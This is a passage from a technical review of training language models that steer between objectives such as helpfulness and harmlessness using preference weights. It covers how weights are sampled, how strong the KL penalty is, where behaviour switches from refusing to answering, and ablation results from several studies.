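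At that point the average gradient for $a$ is zero under any symmetric distribution, because the two objectives pull equally in opposite directions. The average gradient for $b$ comes entirely from the covariance part and equals half the variance of $w$, which is 0.078 at a concentration of 0.3, 0.042 at 1 and 0.011 at 5. The initial push towards using the weights is therefore almost seven times stronger at 0.3 than at 5. If every draw is 50/50, the gradient for $b$ is zero and the model never learns to steer. These figures describe only the start of training in a very simple model. Draws near the corners give a strong signal to respond to the weights, but less information about where in between the behaviour should change.

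Enough variation in the weights doesn't guarantee a useful covariance either. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Gupta and colleagues' method of training on labelled pairs of responses. On a 7-billion-parameter model with low-rank adapters, the scores stayed bunched together, and further passes through the data raised them slightly without spreading them out. Lee and colleagues explain that the weights can affect the label only when each response is better on a different objective. If one response is better on both, it is preferred under every weighting, and the model learns nothing about steering from that pair. The original experiments used a larger model, full fine-tuning and longer training, and did produce a spread of behaviour, so the bunching seems to depend on the starting model and the training compute.

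### Why the KL penalty can be too strong

Incomplete conditioning also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. A specialist for objective $i$ gets the full reward $r_i$ and pays a penalty of strength $\beta$. A policy that ignores its weights gets only $\mu_i r_i$ from that objective but pays the same penalty, so the reward moves it less far from its starting behaviour. Lee and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the influence of $r_i$ on the two optimal policies matches exactly when

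$$\beta_{\text{conditioned}} = \mu_i\,\beta_{\text{specialist}}$$

With $k$ objectives and a symmetric sampling distribution, the conditioned policy's penalty should be $k$ times weaker than a specialist's. If the specialist's penalty strength is 0.2, the conditioned policy's should be 0.1 for two objectives and about 0.067 for three.

The result is exact only for a policy that ignores its weights. A model that conditions perfectly receives the full reward $r_i$ at corner $i$, just as the specialist does, and needs no correction there. The scaling is a compromise for models in between. Lee and colleagues tried strengths of 0.1 and 0.067 and got better fronts, which they took as a sign that conditioning was incomplete within their training budget. This evidence is weak because the same runs also raised the target for how far the model could drift, and a weaker penalty would tend to raise rewards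 even in a model that used its weights perfectly.

### What goes wrong at a rarely sampled weight

Low coverage can cause four separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One problem is too few updates at extreme weights. With five objectives and 30,000 uniform draws, about 15 draws include a weight of at least 0.9. A run ten times as long would have about 150, so in this case the distribution mainly affects training speed. *Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* (2024) starts from this problem in models that map weight vectors to solutions of optimisation problems, and it replaces the usual uniform sampling to converge sooner.

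But a longer run doesn't remove interference. In the five-objective case, about 2,000 updates at other weights separate one near-corner update from the next, however long the run is, and all of them change the same parameters. The lemma describes the worst case, where the conflict affects every parameter.

But sharing parameters can also help. Zhong and colleagues compared their conditioned model with 11 specialists, one for each test weight, on helpfulness and harmlessness. The single model had the better front, and they suggest that positive transfer between objectives may be the reason. A fully trained specialist of the same capacity shouldn't do worse than the shared model at its own weight, so the specialists presumably fell short of their best as well.

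Noise is a third problem. Each update relies on a small sample of prompts and responses, and the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. An average over 15 near-corner draws has about 20 times the error of an average over the 6,000 that a two-objective run would have. A developer could multiply the loss on rare draws to correct the balance between common and rare weights, but this would amplify the noise in those draws along with the signal.

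The model must still generalise to weight vectors that are rare in training, so its behaviour there depends mostly on what it learned from other weights. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can go badly in simulated control tasks. They studied a technique that relabels an agent's past experience with the trade-off it achieved instead of the one it was asked for. A hopping robot that keeps falling over achieves much the same poor trade-off every time, so the relabelled weights bunch together. The critic, the network that predicts how well each action will turn out, then trains mostly on a small part of the simplex.

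Relabelling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment, and better in one. Bonin and colleagues call a weight vector abandoned if the agent's return there falls below 90% of what it gets without relabelling. Relabelling left 69% of the simplex abandoned. Cleaning up noisy labels barely helped, but pulling the relabelled weights most of the way back to the requested ones cut the abandoned share to 6%. This is good evidence that the loss of coverage caused the worse results, though the systems tested had far less prior knowledge than a language model.

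A pretrained language model already encodes something about what "80% harmless" means. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then had it balance humour and helpfulness by changing only the prompt text. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained starting model's on the same prompts, so it had learned something general about following weights that carried over to an objective it had never trained on. But a wide range doesn't mean that the responses were the best available at each setting. In Wang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, averaging specialists trained only at the corners worked surprisingly well but fell short at intermediate weights.

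### When nearby weights are enough

Generalisation should suffice when training has covered a nearby weight vector well and the best achievable scores don't change much in between. Suppose a model has learned the optimal behaviour for $w'$ and simply repeats it at $w$. Let $R(w)$ be the list of average rewards under the optimal behaviour for $w$. The loss from repeating the neighbour's behaviour is at most

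$$(w-w')\cdot(R(w)-R(w'))$$

The bound holds because the behaviour for $w'$ is, by definition, at least as good at $w'$ as the behaviour for $w$, so only the change in weights can make it worse at $w$. The bound also holds with a KL penalty.

In the earlier example, a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and a list with legal advice scores 8 and 5. The list becomes the better choice when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.36. A model that has learned to refuse at 0.35 and still refuses at 0.40 gets a weighted score of 5.8 instead of 6.2. The user sees the wrong kind of response, but the loss is small by the user's own weights. If the model still refuses when helpfulness has all the weight, it scores 1 instead of 8.

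*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a related guarantee for agents that face a series of tasks with different reward weights. The loss on a new task is at most a multiple of the distance between its weight vector and the closest one the agent has already solved, plus a term for errors in the agent's value estimates. That agent stores its earlier policies separately and compares their predicted values when it chooses an action. A conditioned language model has one set of parameters, so later updates can degrade what it learned at the neighbouring weight.

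With two objectives, uniform sampling puts thousands of draws near each corner, where one objective has all the weight. With more objectives, even the closest draw may be some distance away. Out of 30,000 uniform draws over five objectives, the draw closest to a given corner typically gives that objective a weight of about 0.93. With ten objectives, it gives about 0.7, so the model has to generalise to one objective alone from examples in which the others together have at least about 30% of the weight.

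## How sharply should behaviour change between neighbouring weights?

A model might refuse a hazardous request at every helpfulness weight up to 40% and answer it from 60% upwards. Poor coverage of the weights in between could cause this, but it could also happen with perfect training, because the optimal policy itself changes sharply in some places and stays flat in others. How sharply it changes depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty relative to the spread of the scores.

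### The best policy for one weight vector

For a single prompt and fixed weights, the training objective $J_w$ has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it for one reward, and the derivation still works if the weighted sum $w\cdot r = \sum_i w_i r_i$ takes that reward's place. A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y)$ to each response, and these must add up to 1. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

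$$w\cdot r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*_w(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(w\cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_w(x)}$$

Here $Z_w(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. The optimum multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted score. If one response scores $\beta$ more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same form, with a weighted sum of value estimates, to improve an agent's policy.

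The formula also shows how fast scores should move. Increasing $w_i$ changes the log-probability of a response at the rate $(r_i(x,y)-\mathbb{E}[r_i])/\beta$, so responses that score above average on objective $i$ become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying this rate by $\pi^*_w(y\mid x)\,r_j(x,y)$ and summing over responses gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\beta}$$

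The covariance is over the optimal policy's responses to the same prompt. For a given spread of responses, a weaker penalty makes scores more sensitive to the weights. But if the policy gives nearly the same response every time, the covariance is close to zero and the scores barely change, as they should.

Weights have to sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. With two objectives and weight $t$ on the first, the average score on the first changes at the rate

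$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_1]}{dt} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)}{\beta}$$

An objective's average score can fall as its weight rises. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that it always rises, but the KL-regularised optimum doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a relevant answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and an incoherent one scores 0 on both. The starting model gives only these two answers, equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. With no weight on helpfulness, the optimum gives the relevant answer 95% of the time. With all the weight on helpfulness, it does so 73% of the time, so average helpfulness falls from 0.95 to 0.73. The relevant answer scores higher on both objectives, but its lead is larger on harmlessness, so moving weight from harmlessness to helpfulness makes it less likely. Average helpfulness can't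 fall in this way at a weight where the two scores have the same standard deviation across the model's responses. So some reversals can be correct behaviour when the rewards have unequal scales.

These formulas describe an ideal. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common training algorithms optimise approximations of this objective.

### An answer and a refusal

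Return to the toy prompt on which an answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness and a refusal scores the reverse, and suppose that the starting model gives both equally often. With weight $t$ on helpfulness, the answer's weighted score is $t$ and the refusal's is $1-t$, so the optimal chance of answering is

$$\frac{e^{t/\beta}}{e^{t/\beta}+e^{(1-t)/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2t-1}{\beta}\right)$$

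| Weight on helpfulness | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 0.40 | 27% | 2% | practically 0% |
| 0.49 | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| 0.51 | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 73% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 0.70 | 88% | 99.97% | practically 100% |

With the strongest of these penalties, the model shifts gradually from refusing to answering, and users can ask for mixtures in between. With a penalty of 0.01, almost all of the change happens within two percentage points of weight. A sweep of the weight in steps of 0.1 would then show five settings that always refuse, one that answers half the time and five that always answer. Gupta and colleagues saw their model collapse into two modes under some training settings. A sweep alone can't distinguish such a failure from a correct response to a weak penalty.

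If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope of an average score at the optimum is at most $1/(2\beta)$ for any prompt, because such scores can vary only so much. This prompt reaches that limit at its midpoint. Developers can use the limit as a quick check. At $\beta=0.2$, a change of 0.1 in the weight can move an average score by at most 0.25, so a larger jump means that the model isn't at the optimum, unless sampling error explains it. At $\beta=0.01$ the limit is 5, which can't rule out any jump because scores can't change by more than 1.

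How sharply behaviour changes depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on $\beta$. In the earlier hunting example, the refusal and the list with legal advice were 7 points apart on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness. If the starting model gives both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the chance of the list rises from 10% to 90% when the weight changes by 0.08. In the answer-or-refuse example, the weight has to change by 0.44 for the same rise. The penalty is the same in both examples, but the score gaps in the hunting example are 5.5 times larger in total.

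The starting model also affects the weight at which behaviour changes. If it answers 90% of the time instead of 50%, the weight at which the optimal model answers half the time moves from 0.5 to 0.28 at $\beta=0.2$, but only to 0.489 at $\beta=0.01$.

### Averages over many prompts

Sweep results are averaged over a test set, and different prompts switch at different weights. Under a weak penalty, the average answering rate at weight $t$ is roughly the share of prompts whose switching point is below $t$. If the switching points are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, only about 3% of prompts switch between 0.49 and 0.51, so the average rises steadily even though the response to each prompt changes abruptly. If half the prompts share a switching point at 0.5, perhaps because they come from one template, the average jumps by about half its range there.

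The sensitivity formula also averages over prompts, so the slope of the test-set score is the mean of the covariances within each prompt, divided by $\beta$. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness across different prompts doesn't affect this slope.

A smooth sweep can therefore hide erratic behaviour on individual prompts. Karouzos and Aletras give an example from LambdaMix, their method of mixing one adapter per objective. They asked Qwen3.5-9B about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to answer. At equal weights, it explained artificial scarcity and warned that fake countdown timers are deceptive. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described inflated "original" prices and kept an ethical caveat. The harmlessness scores were 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8, so the score rose between the second and third responses even though the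 weight on harmlessness fell to zero. Across the whole test set, the average harmlessness score never rose as the weight on harmlessness fell.

### What happens without a penalty

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the responses with the highest weighted score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* treats this concentration as a property of the optimum under weak regularisation, so longer training would not remove it.

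For two objectives, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) plots each policy's weighted score against the weight, which gives a straight line. The best achievable score at each weight is the highest line there, so it follows straight segments that meet at kinks. Behaviour changes only at the kinks, where two policies are tied. The weighted score is therefore continuous there, but the separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness jump. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable score is convex and piecewise linear for any number of objectives.

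To see the pattern, suppose the hunting example has a third response, a list without legal advice, that scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness.

| Weight on helpfulness | Best response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Settings in a sweep of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.36 | Refusal | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.36 to 0.75 | List with legal advice | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 to 1 | List without advice | 9 | 2 | 3 |

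Eleven settings produce only three pairs of scores, and no model could do better. A fourth response that scored 4 and 7 would never appear, because it sits in an inward bend between the refusal and the list with legal advice, which linear weights can't reach. With a KL penalty, the fourth response can appear. At a weight of 0.36 and $\beta=0.2$, it would appear about 17% of the time if the starting model gave all four responses equally often.

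Weak penalties also make the policy more specialised to each weighting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that when the penalty is weak, a policy trained for one weighting does worse than it could under another, unless the same responses are best for both. A conditioned policy can avoid this loss by switching responses, but only if it switches at the right weight.

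Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* why evenly spaced weights often produce clustered solutions, even on a smooth, outward-curving front with no gaps. A weighted sum picks the point where the front's slope matches the ratio of the weights. On a nearly straight stretch, the slope hardly changes, so a small change in weight moves the solution a long way. Where the front bends sharply, a wide range of weights leads to almost the same point.

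For example, suppose the best achievable helpfulness $h$ and harmlessness $s$ satisfy $h^{1.2}+s^{1.2}=1$, which is close to a straight line. As the weight on helpfulness goes from 0 to 0.4, helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.12. It reaches 0.93 at a weight of 0.6, then gains only 0.07 more as the weight goes to 1. To get helpfulness scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a user would need weights of about 0.44, 0.49 and 0.54.

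Evenly spaced scores are therefore a poor test of whether training succeeded. Developers who want a slider that changes the scores evenly can measure the scores after training and assign weights to slider positions accordingly. The shape of the front also affects which training weights are informative. On this front, most of the change happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.3 produces less than half as many draws in that range as uniform sampling does.

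### Jumps and flat stretches with other causes

Gaps in the training weights are an obvious possible cause of abrupt changes in behaviour. If training covers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 but little in between, the rewards don't determine where the model should switch. It may change gradually or all at once, and it may switch at the wrong point.

LambdaMix used very sparse training weights. Karouzos and Aletras cycled through four fixed vectors: the two corners, the midpoint and one random draw. A formula pulled all four to the midpoint at the first of 500 updates, then let them spread out. Under this formula, the corner vectors pass 0.9 after only 18 updates. On the side of the midpoint away from the random draw, weights between the midpoint and 0.9 therefore received about four updates, all near the start of the run. Yet in the sweep on Qwen3.5-9B, ten of the eleven settings were not dominated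 by any other, and there was only one reversal. So a large gap in the training weights doesn't have to cause erratic behaviour, at least when the weights mix the network's parameters directly.

A model that reads its weights as text lacks this built-in continuity. It could respond strongly to a familiar figure such as 50% and barely distinguish less common ones. Over the ten steps of the sweep on Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness moved the wrong way three times and harmlessness twice with prompt conditioning, compared with once and never with LambdaMix. On Olmo 3 7B, both scores moved the wrong way five times with prompt conditioning and never with LambdaMix. If the scores were unrelated to the weights, each would move the wrong way about five times by chance.

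These counts don't show that misread numbers were the cause. Prompt conditioning moved helpfulness by only 0.30 over the whole sweep on Qwen3.5-9B, an average of 0.03 per step, so small fluctuations could produce a reversal. LambdaMix also had twice as many trainable parameters. Karouzos and Aletras's specialists never received any weights as input, yet over four steps on this model, one set had one reversal and the other had two.

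Rounding also creates steps. Suppose an interface rounds weights to one decimal place, and the model behaves optimally on the answer-or-refuse prompt at $\beta=0.2$. Every requested weight from 0.35 to just below 0.45 gives a 27% chance of an answer, and at 0.45 the chance jumps to 50%. A sweep at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would miss these steps, because rounding doesn't change any of those weights.

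Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can turn a gradual change into a sudden one. In the same example, the sampled answering rate rises from 27% to 73% between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the first token decides between answering and refusing, a model decoded greedily refuses every time at 0.4 and answers every time at 0.6. Greedy decoding can also hide changes, because a response may become much more or less probable while remaining the most probable one.

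This is probably why one LambdaMix model had a plateau. Karouzos and Aletras trained Qwen3.6-27B to rewrite comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer. Five of the eleven settings had identical scores on both objectives. They suggest that, where the model was already keeping nearly all the wording, different adapter mixtures produced the same greedy rewrites. This is plausible because the wording score averages fine-grained overlaps, which would rarely match exactly if the texts differed. The plateau appeared in the version that standardises each reward before weighting. Without that step, all eleven settings had different scores, but the score for hiding personal clues had three reversals, compared with none in the standardised version. Sampling several rewrites per comment would show whether the model was still responding to the weights within the plateau.

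The training algorithm can make changes sharper than the KL formula predicts. LambdaMix standardises both the separate rewards and their weighted total across each batch. In the answer-or-refuse example, the difference between the two weighted scores is proportional to $2t-1$, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation cancels the magnitude of $2t-1$ but keeps its sign. A request for 51% helpfulness then pushes the model towards answering as strongly as a request for 100% does. On real prompts the rewards seldom oppose each other so exactly, which should weaken the effect.

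Sometimes a model's behaviour fails to jump between neighbouring weights when it should. Dinh and Huynh (2026) study networks that turn weight vectors into solutions of optimisation problems in *GaussianPSL*. When the Pareto front consists of separate pieces, gradient training can settle on one piece and never find the other, because every small step towards it makes at least one objective worse. A language model could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain prompt once in a million tries. At $\beta=0.01$, the optimal model in the answer-or-refuse example would still refuse at any weight on helpfulness below about 0.43. But a training run that generates eight responses at a time will almost never produce a refusal to reward, however often it samples those weights.

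### Testing a jump with specialists

A developer can test whether the objective itself causes a jump in behaviour by training a specialist policy at the weights on each side of it. The specialists need the same starting model, rewards, penalty strength and decoding method as the conditioned policy. Each specialist is trained for only one weight vector, so gaps in the sampling and errors in interpreting the weights can't affect its behaviour.

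| Specialists' scores | Conditioned policy's scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart | Far apart | The objective calls for a jump |
| Close together | Far apart | The conditioning or the coverage is at fault |
| Far apart | Close together | The policy has not learned to tell the two weights apart |
| Close together | Close together | The flat stretch is correct |

If the conditioned policy matches the specialist on only one side of the jump, it has probably kept the same behaviour at weights where a different one would be better. The weights tested should be close to the jump. Specialists at 0 and 1 will usually differ anyway, so comparing them doesn't help the developer assess a jump at 0.45.

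Karouzos and Aletras used 32,000 generated responses to train LambdaMix and the same number for each specialist, so testing one jump this way would take twice as much compute as the original run. It makes sense to start with checks that need less compute, such as sampling instead of greedy decoding, turning off rounding and rewording the weights in the prompt.

Responses that the model has already generated can provide another check. The optimum at $w'$ is the optimum at $w$ with each probability multiplied by $\exp((w'-w)\cdot r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves an exact formula for how such a change shifts the average of any property of the responses. Applied to two neighbouring weight vectors, it gives

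$$\mathbb{E}_{w'}[r_j]-\mathbb{E}_w[r_j] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(r_j,\;e^{(w'-w)\cdot r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_w\big[e^{(w'-w)\cdot r/\beta}\big]}$$

A developer can sample many responses per prompt at one setting, estimate the right-hand side for each prompt and compare the average with the measured jump. In the answer-or-refuse example at $\beta=0.2$, responses sampled at a weight of 0.4 correctly predict the 73% answering rate at 0.6. The method fails if the responses that should dominate at the second setting never appear in the sample, as at $\beta=0.01$, or if the model is far from the optimum at the first setting.

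Specialists can also fall short of the optimum. At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, against 5.04 and 7.75 for the better of the two specialists trained at those weights. A developer should therefore compare the gap between specialists at neighbouring weights with the gap in the conditioned policy's scores, as well as checking whether the scores match. Near a switching point, two responses are almost tied, so specialists trained at the same weights with different random seeds may learn different ones. A single pair of specialists could then show a jump that a second pair would not reproduce.

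## What happened when experimenters changed the sampling?

The most extreme sampling distribution puts every draw on one weight vector. Karouzos and Aletras tried this in an ablation of LambdaMix, switching off part of the method in each run. LambdaMix uses the weights to set the mixture of adapters that generates a response and to multiply the rewards that score it. The control runs fixed the weights at 50/50 for one or both of these uses and kept the model (Qwen3.5-9B), starting values, data and training budget the same. The table gives the results for helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,354 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at eleven test weights from 0 to 1.

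| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the reward weights or only the mixture did little better than varying neither, because the covariance part of the training gradient is zero unless the reward weights and the model's behaviour change together. With fixed reward weights, every mixture is trained for the same 50/50 balance. If the mixture is fixed instead, the model gets no information about which weights will score its response, so the best it can do is optimize for their average.

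The same thing happened on two other tasks. The first was to solve maths problems while following formatting instructions. Across the sweep, the number of correct answers out of 300 varied by 86 with full LambdaMix, by 15 when training had varied only the mixture, and by 5 when it had varied only the reward weights. The second was to rewrite comments to hide personal clues. The range was 8 comments out of 111 with the full method, and 2 and 1 with the two controls, respectively.

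Very little variation was enough to produce this effect. LambdaMix cycled through only four main weight vectors, yet its helpfulness span was 16 times that of the run with one. So a model needs some variation in the weights to learn to steer, but the ablation doesn't show which variation works best. The evidence on that comes from experiments that changed the Dirichlet concentration.

### Changing the concentration

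Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, with MO-ODPO, their online DPO method. One task used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other was TL;DR, in which the model summarises Reddit posts, with one reward for the summary's quality and another for whether the post supports the summary's claims. They tried concentrations of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.5, and tested at eleven settings.

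On Anthropic-HH, low concentrations produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and higher concentrations made it more steerable. On TL;DR, high concentrations made the policy less steerable, with scores bunched around a single point on the front. The best values were 1 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR. These were also the best values for a comparison model that took its preference weights from the prompt in the same way but was trained with a policy gradient instead of DPO, so the difference between tasks probably isn't specific to DPO.

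Assuming ordinary rounding to one decimal place, the five concentrations gave this coverage:

| Concentration | Draws at the two corners | Draws at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 24% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 38% |

Even at 0.3, about one draw in eight gave the objectives nearly equal weight. The Anthropic-HH model that failed to balance the objectives was therefore trained on many such draws, so a shortage of examples seems unlikely to be the cause.

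Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, using low-rank adapters and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They trained on HH-RLHF, another name for the Anthropic-HH dataset, and compared fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on two pairs of objectives, again at eleven test settings. A concentration of 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Lowering the concentration to 0.5 recovered the front, although none of the three covered everything that the paper's adaptive method reached.

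A concentration of 5 almost never produces weights near 0 or 1. With one draw for each of the 161,000 training prompts, fewer than 300 draws would give either objective a weight of 0.9 or more, compared with about 66,000 at a concentration of 0.5. Yet on harmlessness and helpfulness, the model trained at 5 had as wide a span as the one trained with the adaptive method. It must have learned how to behave at extreme weights mostly from much more balanced ones.

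### What "narrower" meant in the earlier work

Wang and colleagues published two sampling comparisons, one in the main text of their paper and one in an appendix. The main-text comparison used TL;DR, with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, 11-billion-parameter reward models and 6,000 training steps. Across concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, steerability tended to improve as the concentration fell, sometimes with slightly worse scores overall. If each step drew one weight vector, about 3,400 of the 6,000 vectors would have had a weight of at least 0.9 at a concentration of 0.3, compared with about 1,200 at a concentration of 1.

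The appendix compares concentrations of 0.3 and 1 on XSum, a dataset of news articles. One reward again measured whether the article supports the summary, and the other was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Models that mixed their parameters behaved much the same at both concentrations, but the model that received the preference weights in its prompt was sensitive to the change.

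Lee and colleagues later cited this work as showing that prompt-conditioned policies are sensitive to the sampling distribution and steer better as it narrows. Both claims have a basis, but in different experiments. The sensitivity result is from XSum, where Wang and colleagues don't name a better concentration for prompting. The steering result is from TL;DR and covers several methods, including ones that don't use prompts. "Narrow" here refers to a concentration of 0.3, so reading it as weights bunched around the centre would reverse the finding. The same paper warns that very large concentrations, which do bunch the weights, can easily cause collapse.

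Put side by side, the results are more orderly than they look at first.

| Objectives | Study | Concentrations tried | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Gupta and colleagues | 0.3 to 1.5 | Higher, with 1 the best |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Lee and colleagues | 0.5, 1, 5 | 5 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Lee and colleagues | 0.5, 1, 5 | 0.5 rather than 5 |
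| Summary quality and support | Gupta and colleagues | 0.3 to 1.5 | Lower, with 0.7 the best |
| Summary quality and support | Wang and colleagues | 0.3, 0.5, 1 | Lower, for steerability |

The direction of the effect varied with the pair of objectives. Two groups using different models and algorithms found that helpfulness and harmlessness did better when more weights were drawn from the middle of the range. The two papers that agree on summarisation are weaker evidence, since they share three authors and use the same kinds of reward. The most informative comparison is between the two pairs of objectives in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because the model, dataset and algorithm stayed the same and only the objectives changed.

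### Why the effect changes direction

One possible factor is how sharply the best behaviour changes with the weights. In the toy example with one answer and one refusal, training initially pushed the model towards using the weights almost seven times more strongly at a concentration of 0.3 than at 5. Later in training, the advantage reverses. When the model chooses one of two responses with probability $p$, the policy gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so at $p=0.99$ it is only 4% as strong as at $p=0.5$. Once the model nearly always refuses at one corner and answers at the other, more draws there change its behaviour very little. Only draws near the switching point still correct it, and if that point is near the middle, a concentration of 5 produces about five times as many of them as 0.3.

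On this account, corner-heavy sampling helps a model learn that the weights matter, and centre-heavy sampling helps it learn where its behaviour should change. Refusing and answering are very different responses, so a model might learn the difference quickly and then benefit from training on middling weights. Two summaries of one Reddit post differ less, so a model trained mostly on middling weights may not learn to separate them before training ends. Gupta and colleagues did find that scores on TL;DR varied little after one pass through the data and considerably more with further training.

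A longer run at a high concentration would test whether slow learning caused the collapse on TL;DR. If it did, the front should eventually spread out. None of the three papers reports such a run. Gupta and colleagues used the same KL strength and roughly the same reward range for both tasks, so any difference in steepness must come from how much the responses to one prompt vary on each reward. They trained specialists at five weights and could have used them to measure steepness roughly, but they used them to compare whole fronts instead.

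The correlation between rewards is another candidate, and Lee and colleagues measured it. They scored responses from their starting model with both reward models in each pair, computed the rank correlation, and counted how often the two reward models ranked two responses in opposite orders.

| Dataset and objectives | Rank correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and helpfulness | −0.65 | 74% |
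| HH-RLHF, humour and helpfulness | −0.35 | 62% |
| TL;DR, summary quality and faithfulness | −0.19 | 56% |

The ranking fits, since the pair with the strongest conflict favoured centre-heavy sampling and the pairs with weaker conflict favoured the corners. But a ranking of only three pairs can fit by chance, and the TL;DR figure comes from different reward models than the TL;DR sampling experiments used. The calculation may also mix differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only the latter affect how a policy should steer.

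Lee and colleagues also tested a second summarisation pair, with a different reward model for summary quality. The correlation was still −0.19, but the conditioned policy collapsed to a single point, and even separate models trained for each weight vector spread out only slightly. With the original reward model, the policy had produced a front, though many of its settings were dominated by others. So the correlation alone doesn't determine how far a policy can be steered, and no sampling distribution can create a trade-off when the rewards leave almost none.

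The scales of the rewards could also matter, because they determine where the switching points lie. Suppose response A beats response B by 0.1 on helpfulness and loses by 0.3 on humour. A is then the better response only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, which happens in 33% of draws at a concentration of 0.5, 25% at 1 and only 5% at 5. If most humour prompts have switching points this far from 0.5, then at a concentration of 5 the model would see almost only weights that favour the same response.

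This would reproduce what Lee and colleagues saw on humour and helpfulness, whatever the correlation. They trained the policy on unscaled rewards, and their humour score is the raw output of a classifier, so its scale need not match that of the helpfulness score. A simple check would be to rescale one reward and repeat the comparison. If the location of the switching points is responsible, a concentration of 5 should do much better once rescaling moves them near the centre. This explanation fits Gupta and colleagues' results less well because they scaled every reward to roughly 0 to 1, although two rewards with the same range can still vary by different amounts within a prompt.

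### When no concentration opened the front

The starting model may matter more than the sampling. Lee and colleagues' attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B is the clearest case of a flat result that better sampling didn't fix. They trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, for up to four passes through the data, and rescaled the rewards as the original method does. They searched over three learning rates, two KL strengths and concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and chose the settings on separate validation data. The scores still stayed bunched together, both for harmlessness and helpfulness and for humour and helpfulness.

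They conclude that the spread depends mainly on how steerable the starting model already is. Some of the results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. In one summarisation task, prompt conditioning collapsed to a single point with a 60-million-parameter model but produced a much better spread with a 770-million-parameter one. Tripling the training budget for the intermediate-sized model improved steerability only slightly.

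But the starting model can't fully explain the failed reproduction. When Lee and colleagues trained the same LLaMA-2-7B with PPO, using the same kind of adapter and putting the weights in the prompt, it did spread out. Their own measurements are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. On BeaverTails, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked 74% of response pairs in opposite orders. If that also holds for pairs of responses to the same prompt, the weights should have been able to change most of DPO's labels.

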